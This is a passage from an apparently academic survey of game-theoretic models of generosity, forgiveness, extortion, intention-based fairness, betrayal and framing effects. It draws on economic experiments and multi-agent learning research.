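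Now suppose Bob moves first and refuses by accident. Alice refuses next, but a Reciprocator would also have refused, because Bob had just looked selfish. Bob learns from her refusal mainly that she is not an altruist, and his belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to about 66%. He gives on his next turn, which brings Alice's belief about him back to 50%, and she gives too. Two agents playing tit for tat in turns would have kept refusing until the next mistake.

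For this to work, Bob has to reason about what Alice believes about him, which could lead to an endless regress. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by assuming that the players treat whatever they have both observed as common knowledge. An agent doesn't have to see another's payoff function or strategy, but it must know the payoffs at stake in a choice, and the kinds of agent it considers possible must include the right ones.

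The Reciprocator competed in evolutionary simulations with ten players, where types that earn more tend to replace types that earn less. In the main environment, no two choices had the same payoffs, and the number of options and recipients also varied. Against selfish and altruistic players, the Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, it beat the selfish type at error rates of up to nearly 30%. It also did better than an inequity-averse player that tried to keep total payoffs equal.

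The same agent sustained indirect reciprocity without modification when players never met twice but could watch one another. It could tolerate more than 20% of actions being accidental, but selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. Observation errors do more damage because they leave two players with different beliefs while each assumes that the other saw the same thing.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator's competitors included constant defection, constant cooperation, tit for tat, forgiving strategies and extortion. The Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly every combination of game length, error rate and value of cooperation tested. It also made cooperation possible in shorter and more error-prone games than the older strategies could on their own. Defectors still won in the shortest games with the smallest gains from cooperation.

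The designers supplied the central rule of this reciprocity, that a partner's welfare counts to the extent that the partner is of the same type. They also supplied the list of possible partner types and the friendly starting belief, though the results hold for other starting values. The agent works out for itself who deserves help and when a refusal was justified. The simulations show that the disposition can spread once some agents have it, but not that a learner would acquire it.

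The rule also makes the Reciprocator stop giving to unconditional altruists, which many people would find unattractive. An altruist is not of the same type, so B falls towards 0 as the Reciprocator becomes sure that it is facing one. This takes a while when interactions are private, because both types begin by cooperating. When everyone can watch, altruists reveal their type by helping players already known to be selfish, and the Reciprocator then places no weight on their welfare, however much they have given it.

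## Generosity as giving or forgiving more than is owed

The unconditional altruists that the Bayesian Reciprocator ends up refusing give to agents that have never given anything back, which neither fairness nor reciprocity requires. People call this generous, but they also use the word for letting an offence pass, or for giving others better options and leaving the choice to them. Giving, forgiving and improving options need separate definitions, because an agent can do one without the others. A selfish agent may forgive refusals only because feuds would lower its own payoff. An altruist gives but doesn't forgive, because it never held the refusal against its partner.

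How much an agent owes depends on the standard. If the standard is an equal split, giving 5 out of 10 is fair and giving 7 is generous. Under reciprocity, an agent that receives a gift owes one in return, so generosity starts with giving to someone who has just refused to give.

### Giving without conditions

An altruist's utility adds a fixed share *a* of the other's material payoff to its own. In each round of the giving game, an agent that gives loses 1 and the other gains 3, so an altruist with *a* above 1/3 values the other's gain more than its own loss and keeps giving even to an agent that never gives. An inequity-averse agent would stop because it dislikes falling behind, and an agent playing tit for tat would stop because the other agent had refused to give.

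A fixed weight also sets no limit on the gift. If a dictator with 10 to divide has this utility, each unit given away lowers the dictator's utility by 1 and raises it by *a*, so the dictator gives nothing when *a* is below 1 and everything when it is above 1. Most people give an amount in between. The formula predicts such partial gifts only if money is worth less to people the more they have. If its value grows with the logarithm of the amount, the dictator gives the fraction *a*/(1 + *a*) of the total, so a weight of 1/3 leads to a gift of 2.50.

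### What a gift in the dictator game measures

In 2011, Christoph Engel published a meta-analysis of dictator games that covered 616 treatments from 131 papers. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* reports that dictators in these games gave away 28.35% of their money on average, and about 64% gave something. If dictators value money logarithmically for both players, this average gift corresponds to a weight of about 0.4 on the recipient's value, relative to 1 on their own. An older summary in *Altruism by age and social proximity* adds that dictators rarely gave more than half.

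A weight inferred from dictators' gifts may not reliably measure a person's generosity. John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) ran versions of the game in which the dictator could also take money from the recipient. Dictators often took money, and gave less than in the standard game.

A stable weight on the other player's payoff can't easily explain this. A dictator who passes on 2 when the choice runs from 0 to 10 prefers that to passing on nothing. If money is worth less the more one has, the dictator must also prefer passing on 2 to taking any amount, so the new options should not change the gift. Only dictators who gave nothing in the standard game should start taking. This prediction is close to Nash's condition on bargaining rules that options nobody would choose can't affect the choice.

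Engel's meta-analysis reported no statistically significant effect of the option to take. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) confirmed most of Engel's results but found that this effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026) describes how researchers have interpreted these results. Some think that dictators give to avoid looking mean, which fits the finding that they give less when they can hide their choice. Others think that participants are trying to do what the experimenter seems to want. Krupka and Weber asked people what they considered appropriate in each version of the game, and the answers could explain both the giving and the taking. On that reading, dictators follow a local norm, which changes when they have the option to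 take.

Jiménez-Buedo's own, more basic objection is that researchers call the amount given in a dictator game "generosity" without saying what generosity is, so in practice the word means whatever the game measures. A circular definition can be a useful start. The first thermometers came before a good theory of temperature, and thermometers and theory then helped to improve each other. But she sees little sign of this with dictator games, since many researchers use them to study something else, such as ethnic bias.

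That seems right, but the gifts are still evidence. A dictator who gives away 3 has given up 3, and comparisons between people who faced the same options remain informative. However, it doesn't follow that a gift of 3 reveals a weight that will predict behaviour when the options change. The same caution applies to gifts by language models, which a later section covers.

### Leaving others better options

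The economists James Cox, Daniel Friedman and Vjollca Sadiraj offered a way to compare acts by the options they leave open, in *Revealed Altruism* (2008). Suppose A acts first and B then chooses from the outcomes that remain. Let m be the most that B could end up with and y the most that A could end up with. Option set G is "more generous than" option set F if

$$m_G \ge m_F \quad\text{and}\quad m_G - m_F \ge y_G - y_F$$

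So A must not reduce B's best possible payoff, and A's own best possible payoff must not rise by more than B's.

Suppose A has 1 and B has nothing. If A keeps the 1, the most A can get is 1 and the most B can get is 0. If A sends it, B receives 3 and can return any part of it, so either could end up with as much as 3. Sending raises B's maximum by 3 and A's by 2, so it is the more generous act. If A would also get a bonus of 5 when B returned everything, sending would raise A's maximum by 7, which is more than it raises B's. The second condition then fails, and the ordering doesn't rank the two acts. This is sensible, because A may be sending the 1 as an investment.

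The ordering doesn't need a standard of what is owed. In the ultimatum game, an offer of 9 out of 10 is more generous than an offer of 5, which is more generous than an offer of 2, but the ordering doesn't determine which of these offers count as generous. It doesn't depend on A's motive either, so a selfish investor who expects a good return can choose the more generous set. Cox and colleagues added the assumption that people become more altruistic towards someone who has left them a more generous set, which turns the ordering into part of a theory of reciprocity.

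Dictators may give less when they can also take because the option to take changes which act is the least generous. In the standard dictator game, the least generous act is passing on nothing. When the dictator can take 5, passing on nothing is more generous than several of the alternatives. Someone who only wants to avoid the least generous options will therefore give a little in the standard game and nothing in the game that allows taking.

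### Gifts between learning agents

In research on learning agents, gifting means that an agent can reward other agents as one of its actions, and it need not be generous. Suppose A irrevocably promises B 40% of whatever A earns in the giving game. Giving then costs B 1 and earns A 3, of which B gets back 1.2, so even a selfish B gives. A does best by not giving, so it ends with 1.8 and B ends with 0.2. A has given away much of its income but kept nine-tenths of the joint gain, so its promise is more like payment for B's gift than generosity.

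The result is better if both agents must hand over the same fraction of their payoffs. When that fraction exceeds 1/4, both agents give and each ends with 2. The threshold is 1/4 because sharing a quarter of one's payoff has the same effect on one's choices as an altruistic weight of 1/3. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies how little reward agents must transfer, in general, to resolve a dilemma.

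Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, kept their agents selfish but let them give reward away. The agents played coordination games in which the better equilibrium is risky, such as Stag Hunt. Gifts helped by steering learning, so that the agents reached that equilibrium from a wider range of starting points. In a single round, a gift that doesn't change the partner's choice only reduces the giver's reward, so a selfish agent has no reason to keep giving once the partner's behaviour has settled.

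*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that agents using an earlier method called LIO learn what rewards to give others, but these rewards don't come out of the giver's own. Such agents can be helpful, but they can't be generous if generosity requires a sacrifice. The agents in the 2024 paper do split their own reward, and they give a larger share to partners whose actions have helped them. This protects them from exploitation but makes their gifts conditional, and therefore closer to reciprocity than to altruism.

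*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) criticises this research for treating gifts only as numbers added to a reward, when agents may need to hand over things that others require for a task. In its test, each agent has a door to open, but the agents share one key. An agent that has opened its own door must drop the key for the others to use, and they get no signal that it has done so. Several advanced learning algorithms failed to learn this, although it would have earned the whole group a large bonus. Dropping the key is an example of leaving others better options, and like reciprocity, it is hard to learn because the benefit arrives late.

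### Forgiving a refusal

Forgiveness matters most when agents make mistakes. In the previous section, one accidental refusal led two agents playing tit for tat into a long feud. Generous tit for tat always returns a gift and, after a refusal, still gives with probability q. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, used this value for q:

$$q = \min\left(1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right)$$

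In the giving game, both expressions equal 2/3. This matches the earlier finding that a partner gains by giving more often only if the agent's degree of reciprocity, here 1 − q, is above 1/3. If q is 2/3, the partner earns 2 whatever it does, and if q is higher, it earns more by refusing. The formula therefore gives the most forgiveness an agent can show without rewarding refusal.

More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but gives a constant refuser more:

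| Forgiveness q | Further refusals expected after one mistake | Constant refuser's payoff per round | Forgiver's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.67 |

A little forgiveness repairs most of the damage that mistakes cause. Raising the probability of forgiving a refusal from 1/3 to 2/3 prevents only 1.5 more refusals per mistake, and it doubles what an agent that always refuses gets.

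The best amount of forgiveness also depends on how well agents keep their relationships apart. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, studied agents that play the giving game with several partners at once and sometimes respond to one partner based on what another has just done. Among agents playing tit for tat, a single constant refuser eventually ended all cooperation on any network, even when these mix-ups were very rare. When agents forgave a third of refusals, the damage stayed close to the refuser. The most robust level of forgiveness was zero without mix-ups, rose as they became more common, and then fell again. Once mix-ups are frequent, agents can't stop refusals from spreading, and it becomes more important to keep the refuser's payoff low.

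*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies Forgiver, a strategy that needs no random choices. It answers a refusal to cooperate with one refusal, then offers to cooperate again even if the partner has refused a second time. When agents took turns and made errors, Forgiver was the most common member of a stable mix of cooperative strategies.

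### Extortion and generosity in one formula

The extortion strategy from the previous section, which always earns twice as much as its partner, belongs to a wider family that Press and Dyson named zero-determinant strategies. A player using one forces a linear relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write the relation in a form equivalent to

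$$s_{\text{other}} - \kappa = \chi\,(s_{\text{own}} - \kappa)$$

Here κ is a baseline score, and χ is the other player's distance from it divided by the distance of the player using the strategy. In the cases that matter here, χ lies between 0 and 1. An extortioner sets κ to 0, the payoff of mutual refusal, so with χ = 1/2 the other player gets half as much as the extortioner. A generous player sets κ to 2, the payoff of mutual giving, so with χ = 1/2 the other player falls short of 2 by half as much as the generous player does. When cooperation is incomplete, the extortioner therefore takes the larger share of the gain, while the generous player takes the larger share of the loss.

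In the giving game, an agent can achieve that generous relation by always returning a gift and forgiving a refusal with probability 2/7. The limiting cases are generous tit for tat with a forgiveness probability of 2/3, at χ = 0, and plain tit for tat, at χ = 1.

When the two strategies with χ = 1/2 meet each other or themselves, the row player's average payoff per round is:

| | Against generous | Against extortioner |
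|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 2 | 0.67 |
| **Extortioner** | 1.33 | 0 |

An extortioner earns more than a generous agent when the two play each other, but against any given opponent of either type, a generous agent earns more than an extortioner would. In a group where everyone plays everyone else, an extortioner's one advantage is that it has one more generous opponent than a generous agent does, because a generous agent can't play itself. This advantage puts the extortioner ahead in a group of two and leaves the two types even in a group of three. In any larger group, the generous agents earn more on average, whatever the mix.

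Stewart and Plotkin prove a more general result about populations in which agents copy successful strategies. When payoff differences have only a weak effect on copying, a generous strategy of this family resists replacement by any other strategy if χ is below 1 and at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), where N is the population size. This minimum is about 1/2 in a large population, which means that forgiving versions of tit for tat in the giving game can forgive at most about 2/7 of refusals. With ten agents, the limit is about 0.24. Both limits are considerably stricter than Nowak and Sigmund's 2/3, which is the most an agent can forgive without rewarding a single partner for refusing.

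In simulations where populations could adopt any strategy based on the previous round, extortioners were common in very small populations. Larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. But according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion can help cooperation get started, even though it can't be the final outcome of evolution. Extortioners lose nothing in the long run to agents that never cooperate, so they can survive where generous agents would lose payoff.

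These populations had fixed payoffs. Singer (2015), in *Game Theory Calls Cooperation Into Question*, reports that Stewart and Plotkin later let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. Mutations that raised the temptation to defect spread until cooperation collapsed. The success of generosity therefore depends on payoffs staying within bounds, and agents that can change the terms of their own interactions may not keep them there.

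Generosity can also earn more than extortion because people will accept a loss to punish an extortioner. In an earlier experiment by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, generous computer strategies earned more than extortionate ones against human players. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated this with 256 students and varied the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When the students knew, the extortionate strategy earned 2.94 per round over 500 rounds and the generous one 2.26, but the two earned about the same over 60 rounds. When the students didn't know, the generous strategy earned more at both lengths. People seem to punish greed partly because they think it comes from a person, so an openly artificial agent may escape some of that punishment.

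### Generous proposers and strict receivers

A generous agent might also do good by example. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a model of the ultimatum game with 100 simulated human proposers and 100 simulated human receivers. Proposers offer either half of the sum or a tenth, and receivers either insist on half or accept a tenth. The simulated humans copy others in the same role and are more likely to copy higher earners. The AI agents never change their strategy.

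AI proposers always offered half, which is generous only in the sense that many receivers would have accepted less. AI receivers always rejected offers of a tenth. When payoffs had little influence on copying, one AI receiver was enough to make both human populations fair, while one AI proposer made the human proposers fair but the receivers only partly so. When payoffs had a very strong influence, no number of AI proposers that Song and colleagues tried worked at all, but about 58 AI receivers did.

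When proposers are generous, a receiver who accepts any offer gets half, the same as a strict receiver who rejects low offers, so receivers have no reason to be strict. But when receivers are lenient, human proposers can make low offers and keep 90% of the money. Strict receivers make low offers unprofitable, because a rejected proposer gets nothing.

Song and colleagues then designed an AI proposer that offers half only to receivers who insist on it, and a tenth to everyone else. About 8 of these were enough to produce fairness when payoffs had the strongest influence. Across all settings, though, they produced almost complete fairness in about 50% of cases, compared with 88% for mixtures of the unconditional AI proposers and receivers. They also achieve fairness by making low offers to the least demanding people, who are treated unfairly in the meantime. The model assumes these proposers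 know every receiver's threshold in advance, and it leaves out the cost of running the AI agents. No people took part, so the results show only what would follow if people copied success as the model assumes.

### Does generosity feed exploiters?

The objection that others will exploit generous agents is largely correct when the giving is unconditional. A selfish partner that can learn will find that it loses nothing by refusing to cooperate, as the selfish learner did against Morri and colleagues' purely cooperative agent. An altruist might reply that it values the partner's gain and is content with the exchange. That is a fair answer if the altruist is spending its own money, but a much weaker one if it acts for an owner who does not share its concern for the partner, or if others see the exploiter's success and copy it.

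Forgiveness has a better defence. Consider a large population in which a fraction f of agents return every gift and forgive refusals with probability q, while the rest always refuse. A forgiver averages 2f − q(1 − f) per round, and a refuser averages 3qf. The forgivers earn more when

$$f > \frac{q}{2(1-q)}$$

With a forgiveness of 0.1, the forgivers need to make up about 6% of the population to earn more than the refusers. With 2/7 they need 20%, and with 2/3 they never earn more at any share. The refusers exploit the forgivers in every case, but they can still earn less than the forgivers when forgiveness is below 2/3.

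Very forgiving agents therefore have trouble getting started among refusers, while strict ones have much less trouble. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, agents close to constant refusal spread first, then agents close to tit for tat displaced them, and generous tit for tat took over only after that. Discover magazine described this as a story in which nice guys can't succeed without help from some not-so-nice ones. An agent's designer can't count on that help. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of tournament they ran.

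An agent can also forgive on stricter terms, such as requiring a costly apology. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* models agents that can make such an apology after breaking a commitment. In its simulations, forgiveness survives if apologies are sincere, which the model defines as costly enough. An exploiter then bears the cost each time it is forgiven, while an agent that made an honest mistake can still bear the cost of one apology.

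*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate fully with their own kind but that no opponent can outscore in the long run. One of them, CAPRI, remembers the last three rounds. It punishes a refusal once, accepts punishment for its own mistakes and takes opportunities to restore cooperation. In simulations, it prevailed over other strategies in a wide range of conditions. Such an agent forgives, but it isn't generous in Stewart and Plotkin's sense because it never accepts the larger share of the loss. An agent may not need generosity if its only aim is to recover from mistakes without rewarding exploiters.

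## Intention, betrayal and wording, which final payoffs leave out

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game keeps 8 out of 10 and offers 2. An inequity-averse responder accepts or rejects depending only on its α, the weight it puts on getting less than the proposer. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested whether the decision also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. In each of their four games, the proposer chose between the 8–2 split and one alternative.

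| Alternative to 8–2 | Share of responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| 8–2 again (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

In all four games, accepting leaves the proposer with 8 and the responder with 2, and rejecting leaves both with nothing. A utility function that depends only on the final split must rank these two outcomes the same way in every game, so it can't explain why the rejection rate varies fivefold.

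People's judgements of kindness vary in the same order. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students to rate offers from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). The 8–2 offer averaged −71.9 when the proposer could have chosen any split in whole francs, −47.7 when the only alternative was 2–8, −31.5 when there was no alternative, and −9.1 when every alternative was worse for the recipient. The students apparently didn't expect a proposer to accept the small share to be kind. But they still rated a forced 8–2 as unkind and a forced 2–8 as kind (+41.1, against +62.0 with a free choice), so both outcome and intention mattered to them. Falk and Fischbacher's theory therefore multiplies the payoff gap by an intention factor, which is 1 for a fully intentional act and lower otherwise.

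Bolton and Ockenfels, whose model compares an agent's share with an equal one, replied without mentioning intentions. They suggested that when an equal split isn't available, people treat the nearest available split as the fair one. An offer of 8–2 is then fair when the alternative is 10–0 and unfair when it is 5–5. This explains the result, but it means that fairness depends on the available alternatives as well as the final split.

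Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, tested whether responders care who makes an offer as well as how the money is distributed. In one version of their game, a proposer divided $10 between herself and a responder, and a rejection sent a fixed sum to a third player. In the other, she divided the $10 between the responder and the third player, and a rejection sent the fixed sum to her. The possible distributions were the same in both versions, except that the proposer and the third player swapped places. Responders rejected low offers more often when the rejection money went to the third player, leaving the proposer with nothing, which is hard to explain unless they cared who had made the offer. Models based only on intention also failed, because some responders rejected offers even when the proposer would get nothing either way, which hurt only themselves and a bystander.

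### Kindness that depends on beliefs

*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) proposes a model in which players' utility depends on their beliefs as well as their payoffs. To judge B's kindness, A needs a belief about what B will do and a belief about what B expects A to do. From these two beliefs, A can infer which outcomes B thought it was choosing between.

A then compares the payoff that B meant A to have with an "equitable" payoff. This is halfway between the most and the least that B could have given A, leaving out options that would have been worse for both. Dividing the difference by the full range of payoffs B could have given A produces a kindness score:

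$$f_B = \frac{\pi_A - \pi_A^{\text{equitable}}}{\pi_A^{\text{highest}} - \pi_A^{\text{lowest}}}$$

A's own kindness to B, f_A, has the same form. A's utility is its material payoff plus a term that joins the two scores:

$$U_A = \pi_A + f_B\,(1 + f_A)$$

The value of f_B is positive when B is kind and negative when B is unkind, so A gains utility by returning B's kindness or unkindness.

In the giving game, if B expects A to give, B can leave A with 2 by giving or −1 by refusing. The midpoint is 0.5 and the range is 3, so giving scores 1/2 and refusing scores −1/2. The scores are the same if B expects A to refuse. If A believes that B will give, giving back raises f_A from −1/2 to 1/2, which adds 1/2 to A's utility but lowers its payoff by 1, so A refuses. If a gift instead takes only 0.4 from the giver and brings the recipient 1.2, the extra 1/2 is more than the giver loses. Mutual giving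 is then a "fairness equilibrium", in which both agents choose what is best for them given their beliefs and all the beliefs are correct. Mutual refusal is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes, because an agent that expects a refusal would lose utility by being kind, in addition to the payoff it gives up.

Rabin wanted fairness to matter less as the stakes rise, since few people would turn down a million dollars out of ten million to punish greed. But in this game, his formula oddly makes A's decision to return a gift depend on how much A gives up, not how much B gains, because the kindness score is always 1/2 or −1/2. A will give up 0.4 to return a gift whether B gains 1.2 or 120. Multiplying all of a Rabin agent's rewards by ten also makes it more selfish, unless the kindness term is multiplied as well.

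Inequity-averse agents can also settle on either mutual giving or mutual refusal, as the section on comparing payoffs showed, so the existence of both equilibria doesn't prove that a model needs beliefs. The two models differ when B is forced to give. An inequity-averse A with β of at least 1/4 still gives in return. Rabin's A refuses, because a forced gift has zero kindness and so A has no reason to reciprocate. The students in Zurich, who rated a forced 2–8 at +41.1, fell between the two models.

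Rabin uses another version of the concert game, in which A prefers opera and B prefers boxing, to argue that payoffs must depend on beliefs. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose B goes to boxing. If B expected to meet A there, B has done nothing unkind, and A does best by going to boxing too. If B expected A to be at the opera and went to boxing anyway, B has given up its own payoff to hurt A. When the stakes are small enough, A then prefers opera out of spite. So A strictly prefers boxing in one case and opera in the other, although B does the same thing in both. No set of numbers in the four cells of a payoff table can produce both preferences.

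Adding kindness to the model can also remove equilibria. In Chicken, the standard equilibria have one player daring and the other backing down. When the material stakes are low, both equilibria disappear, because the player who should back down would rather hurt both players than reward the one who dared. Rabin also proves that every game has at least one "unkind equilibrium", so no choice of material payoffs can guarantee that the players part on good terms.

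### When one agent moves first

Rabin wrote the model for players who choose at the same time, and it works badly in a simple trust game. A has 1 and can keep it or send it to B, who then receives 3 and can keep everything or return half. If A is sure that B will return 1.5, sending is better for both of them than keeping. Rabin's measure of kindness excludes options that are worse for both, so it excludes keeping the 1 and leaves no alternative to compare with sending. Sending therefore counts as zero kindness, and B, with no kindness to repay, keeps the 3. As a result, the model has no equilibrium in which A is sure to trust and B is sure to repay.

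Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004) extended the model to games in which players move in sequence. Players revise their beliefs about one another's intentions after every move, and must choose well given those beliefs at every point the game could reach. When judging kindness, the extended model excludes an option only if it is wasteful whatever the other player does. Keeping the 1 is not wasteful under this rule, because B might have kept everything, so sending it counts as kind.

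How kind A is in sending still depends on what A expected. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness in units of payoff. If A expects nothing back, sending gives B 3 instead of 0, which is 1.5 above the midpoint. If A expects 1.5 back, sending gives B only 1.5 instead of 0, so the kindness is 0.75. Let Y be the weight that B puts on reciprocity. If A expected nothing, B returns half when Y is at least 2/3. If A expected repayment, Y must be at least 4/3. At Y = 1, B therefore wants to repay if A didn't expect it and keep everything if A did. A's expectation and B's behavior are consistent only if B repays with probability 2/3 and A expects this.

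This also shows why such games are laborious to solve. In an ordinary game with moves in sequence, a theorist can work backwards, finding B's best reply first and then A's best move. Here B's best reply depends on what A expected B to do, so the theorist must solve for actions and beliefs together even at the last move. Ten rounds of the giving game have nearly 350,000 histories after which an agent might have to choose, and it needs beliefs about intentions at each one. The analysis usually doesn't yield a single prediction either. Even the ultimatum game has an equilibrium in which the proposer makes an offer the responder is certain to reject, because each believes the other means harm.

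### Betrayal in the trust game

Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, use the trust game to argue more generally that many moral criticisms of an act refer to the past. An act is ungrateful if it harms a benefactor, disloyal if it betrays a friend who has been loyal, and untrustworthy if it breaks a promise. They describe betrayal in game terms, as a case where A knowingly gives B a choice between benefiting them both and benefiting itself even more while hurting A badly, and B chooses the second.

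A theorist can model altruism by adjusting the utilities at the end points of a game before solving it. Conitzer and colleagues argue that betrayal can't be handled this way, because how much player B ought to care about player A depends on what A did and what A was risking. The theorist therefore has to work this out while solving the game.

If A sends 1 and B keeps all 3, the final payoffs are 0 and 3. The payoffs are the same if an experimenter gives B 3 and A nothing, and B passes nothing on, but B has betrayed A only in the first case. People seem to particularly dislike losses from betrayal. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser developed the concept of "betrayal aversion" from the older idea that people dislike risk. In their experiments, people wanted better odds before trusting a person than before accepting a lottery with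 the same payoffs.

The evidence on people who are trusted is weaker. James Cox compared the two cases above in an experiment in 2000. In one condition, people who had been trusted gave back no more than people who had only received the money, and in another the difference was about a third. In general, experiments have found clearer effects of intention on punishment than on reward. This matters for a model of how people behave, but less for the argument of Conitzer and colleagues, which is about what would be wrong. Many people would think keeping the 3 worse in the first case, even if they might do it themselves.

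Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*, had already proposed a method for this. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the method solves the game for selfish players, changes their preferences based on the solution, and solves it again. After the change, B wants A to get at least what A could have had under the previous solution, unless this would leave B with less than B had under that solution.

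Take the version of the trust game that Conitzer and colleagues draw. A has $100 and can send $0, $50 or $100, which the experimenter triples. B can return money only in multiples of $100. Applying the description literally gives this sequence:

| Stage | What happens | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish players | A sends nothing | 100 | 0 |
| First revision | A sends 50, B returns 100 | 150 | 50 |
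| Second revision | A sends 100, B returns 200 | 200 | 100 |

After the first stage, B must leave A with at least 100. If A sends 50, B can do that only by returning 100, which leaves A with 150. This becomes the new minimum, so if A now sends 100, B has to return 200. Another revision changes nothing, so the process ends with full trust and a generous return.

However, the result depends heavily on the size of the steps. If B can return any amount, B meets the first requirement by giving back exactly what A sent. A then ends with 100 whatever A does, and so has no positive reason to trust B. If A sends everything anyway, B keeps the whole gain of 200. The method stops B from leaving A worse off for having trusted, which is arguably the core of betrayal, but it has no principle for dividing the gain. That would require something like a bargaining solution.

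Letchford and colleagues defined the concept only for two-player games with perfect information, where each player sees every earlier move. The definition therefore excludes the basic form of the giving game and most of the simulated worlds in which researchers train agents. Conitzer and colleagues list extending it beyond these limits as future work.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Some moral differences don't appear even in the full game tree, which includes all the earlier moves. In a case that Conitzer and colleagues discuss, a runaway train will kill one person on the track unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill a different person. Either action ends with one death, and the two branches of the tree are mirror images, so nothing in the tree distinguishes letting the first person die from killing the second. Many philosophers and many other people think that diverting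 the train is wrong because it does harm, while leaving it alone only allows harm.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest labelling one action at every decision point as "passive". A rule could then treat harm from an active choice as worse than equal harm from the passive one. This small addition to the game tree would also distinguish two versions of the giving game that have the same payoffs. Normally, refusing to give is the passive action. But if a standing order transfers the gift each round unless A cancels it, refusing becomes an active choice to stop a payment that B was about to receive.

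The example also shows that the modeller has to decide what counts as passive. This is fairly obvious for a person standing by a railway switch, but for a software agent that runs continuously and carries out scheduled instructions, "doing nothing" might mean sending no new commands or switching itself off. The choice of default can therefore change whether the same behaviour is labelled active or passive. The label also doesn't indicate whether a person deserves the harm, which Conitzer and colleagues think may need a further extension when the reasons lie outside the game.

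A formal logic of games can at least record that player 1 faces a hard choice. In *Ethical dilemmas in strategic games*, Naumov and Yew add an operator for dilemmas to such a logic. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if it must consciously choose which of them will be true. They prove that this operator can't be defined using an earlier one for blameworthiness. But when the dilemma is between "the first person dies" and "the second person dies", the operator doesn't distinguish the more passive choice from the other.

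### What an act is called

People often violate description invariance, the assumption that renaming the actions in a game changes nothing. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews the experiments that show this. Participants in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated at different rates depending on whether the experimenters called it the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". Labelling the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B also changed their behaviour. In the ultimatum game, responders turned down offers more often when the instructions described this as rejecting the proposer's offer than when they described it as reducing the proposer's payoff.

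Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists need language-based preferences, where utility depends on both the payoffs and the words used to describe the available actions. For example, an agent might lose m units of utility by choosing an action labelled "cheating" in its instructions. In the giving game, this agent always gives if refusal is labelled "cheating" and m is above 1, and always refuses if refusal is labelled "option B".

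Some of these results have a less radical explanation. A player who reads "community game" may think the partner is more likely to cooperate. If an inequity-averse agent gives only when it puts that chance above 50%, a name that raises its estimate from 40% to 60% will make it give, even though its utility function is the same.

That explanation doesn't work when nobody else has a move to predict. In the trade-off game, one person, who can see all the sums, chooses between giving three people equal amounts and giving them a larger total divided unequally. More people chose the larger total when researchers called it "more generous" and the equal allocation "less generous", and more chose the equal allocation when it was called "more fair" and the other "less fair". People may still learn from the label what others would consider right, and several of the experiments found that the wording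 changed participants' view of the right act.

Lying provides further evidence because it depends on language. In Uri Gneezy's sender-receiver game, the sender knows which of two options would pay the other player more, and can tell the truth or lie about it. Many senders told the truth at a cost to themselves. People behaved differently when they chose directly between the same sums of money, with no message to send, so the amounts alone can't explain the honesty.

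Some experimenters found that dictators were more generous when the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take it, but Capraro and colleagues cite four other studies that did not find this. They report general agreement that morally loaded instructions affect dictators, but no such agreement about this framing.

Conitzer and colleagues draw a practical distinction here. A system meant to predict human moral judgements would have to reproduce the effects of wording, while a system meant to judge coherently might have to resist them. An agent that responds to labels is also open to manipulation by whoever writes the labels. (A later section looks at how wording affects language models.)

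### Whether a richer outcome would do

A defender of standard game theory can reply that utility was never meant to depend on money alone. Receiving 2 from someone who could have offered 5 is a different outcome from receiving 2 from someone whose only alternative was to offer 0. If the modeller describes outcomes in enough detail, a player can have a different utility for each, and the standard analysis still applies.

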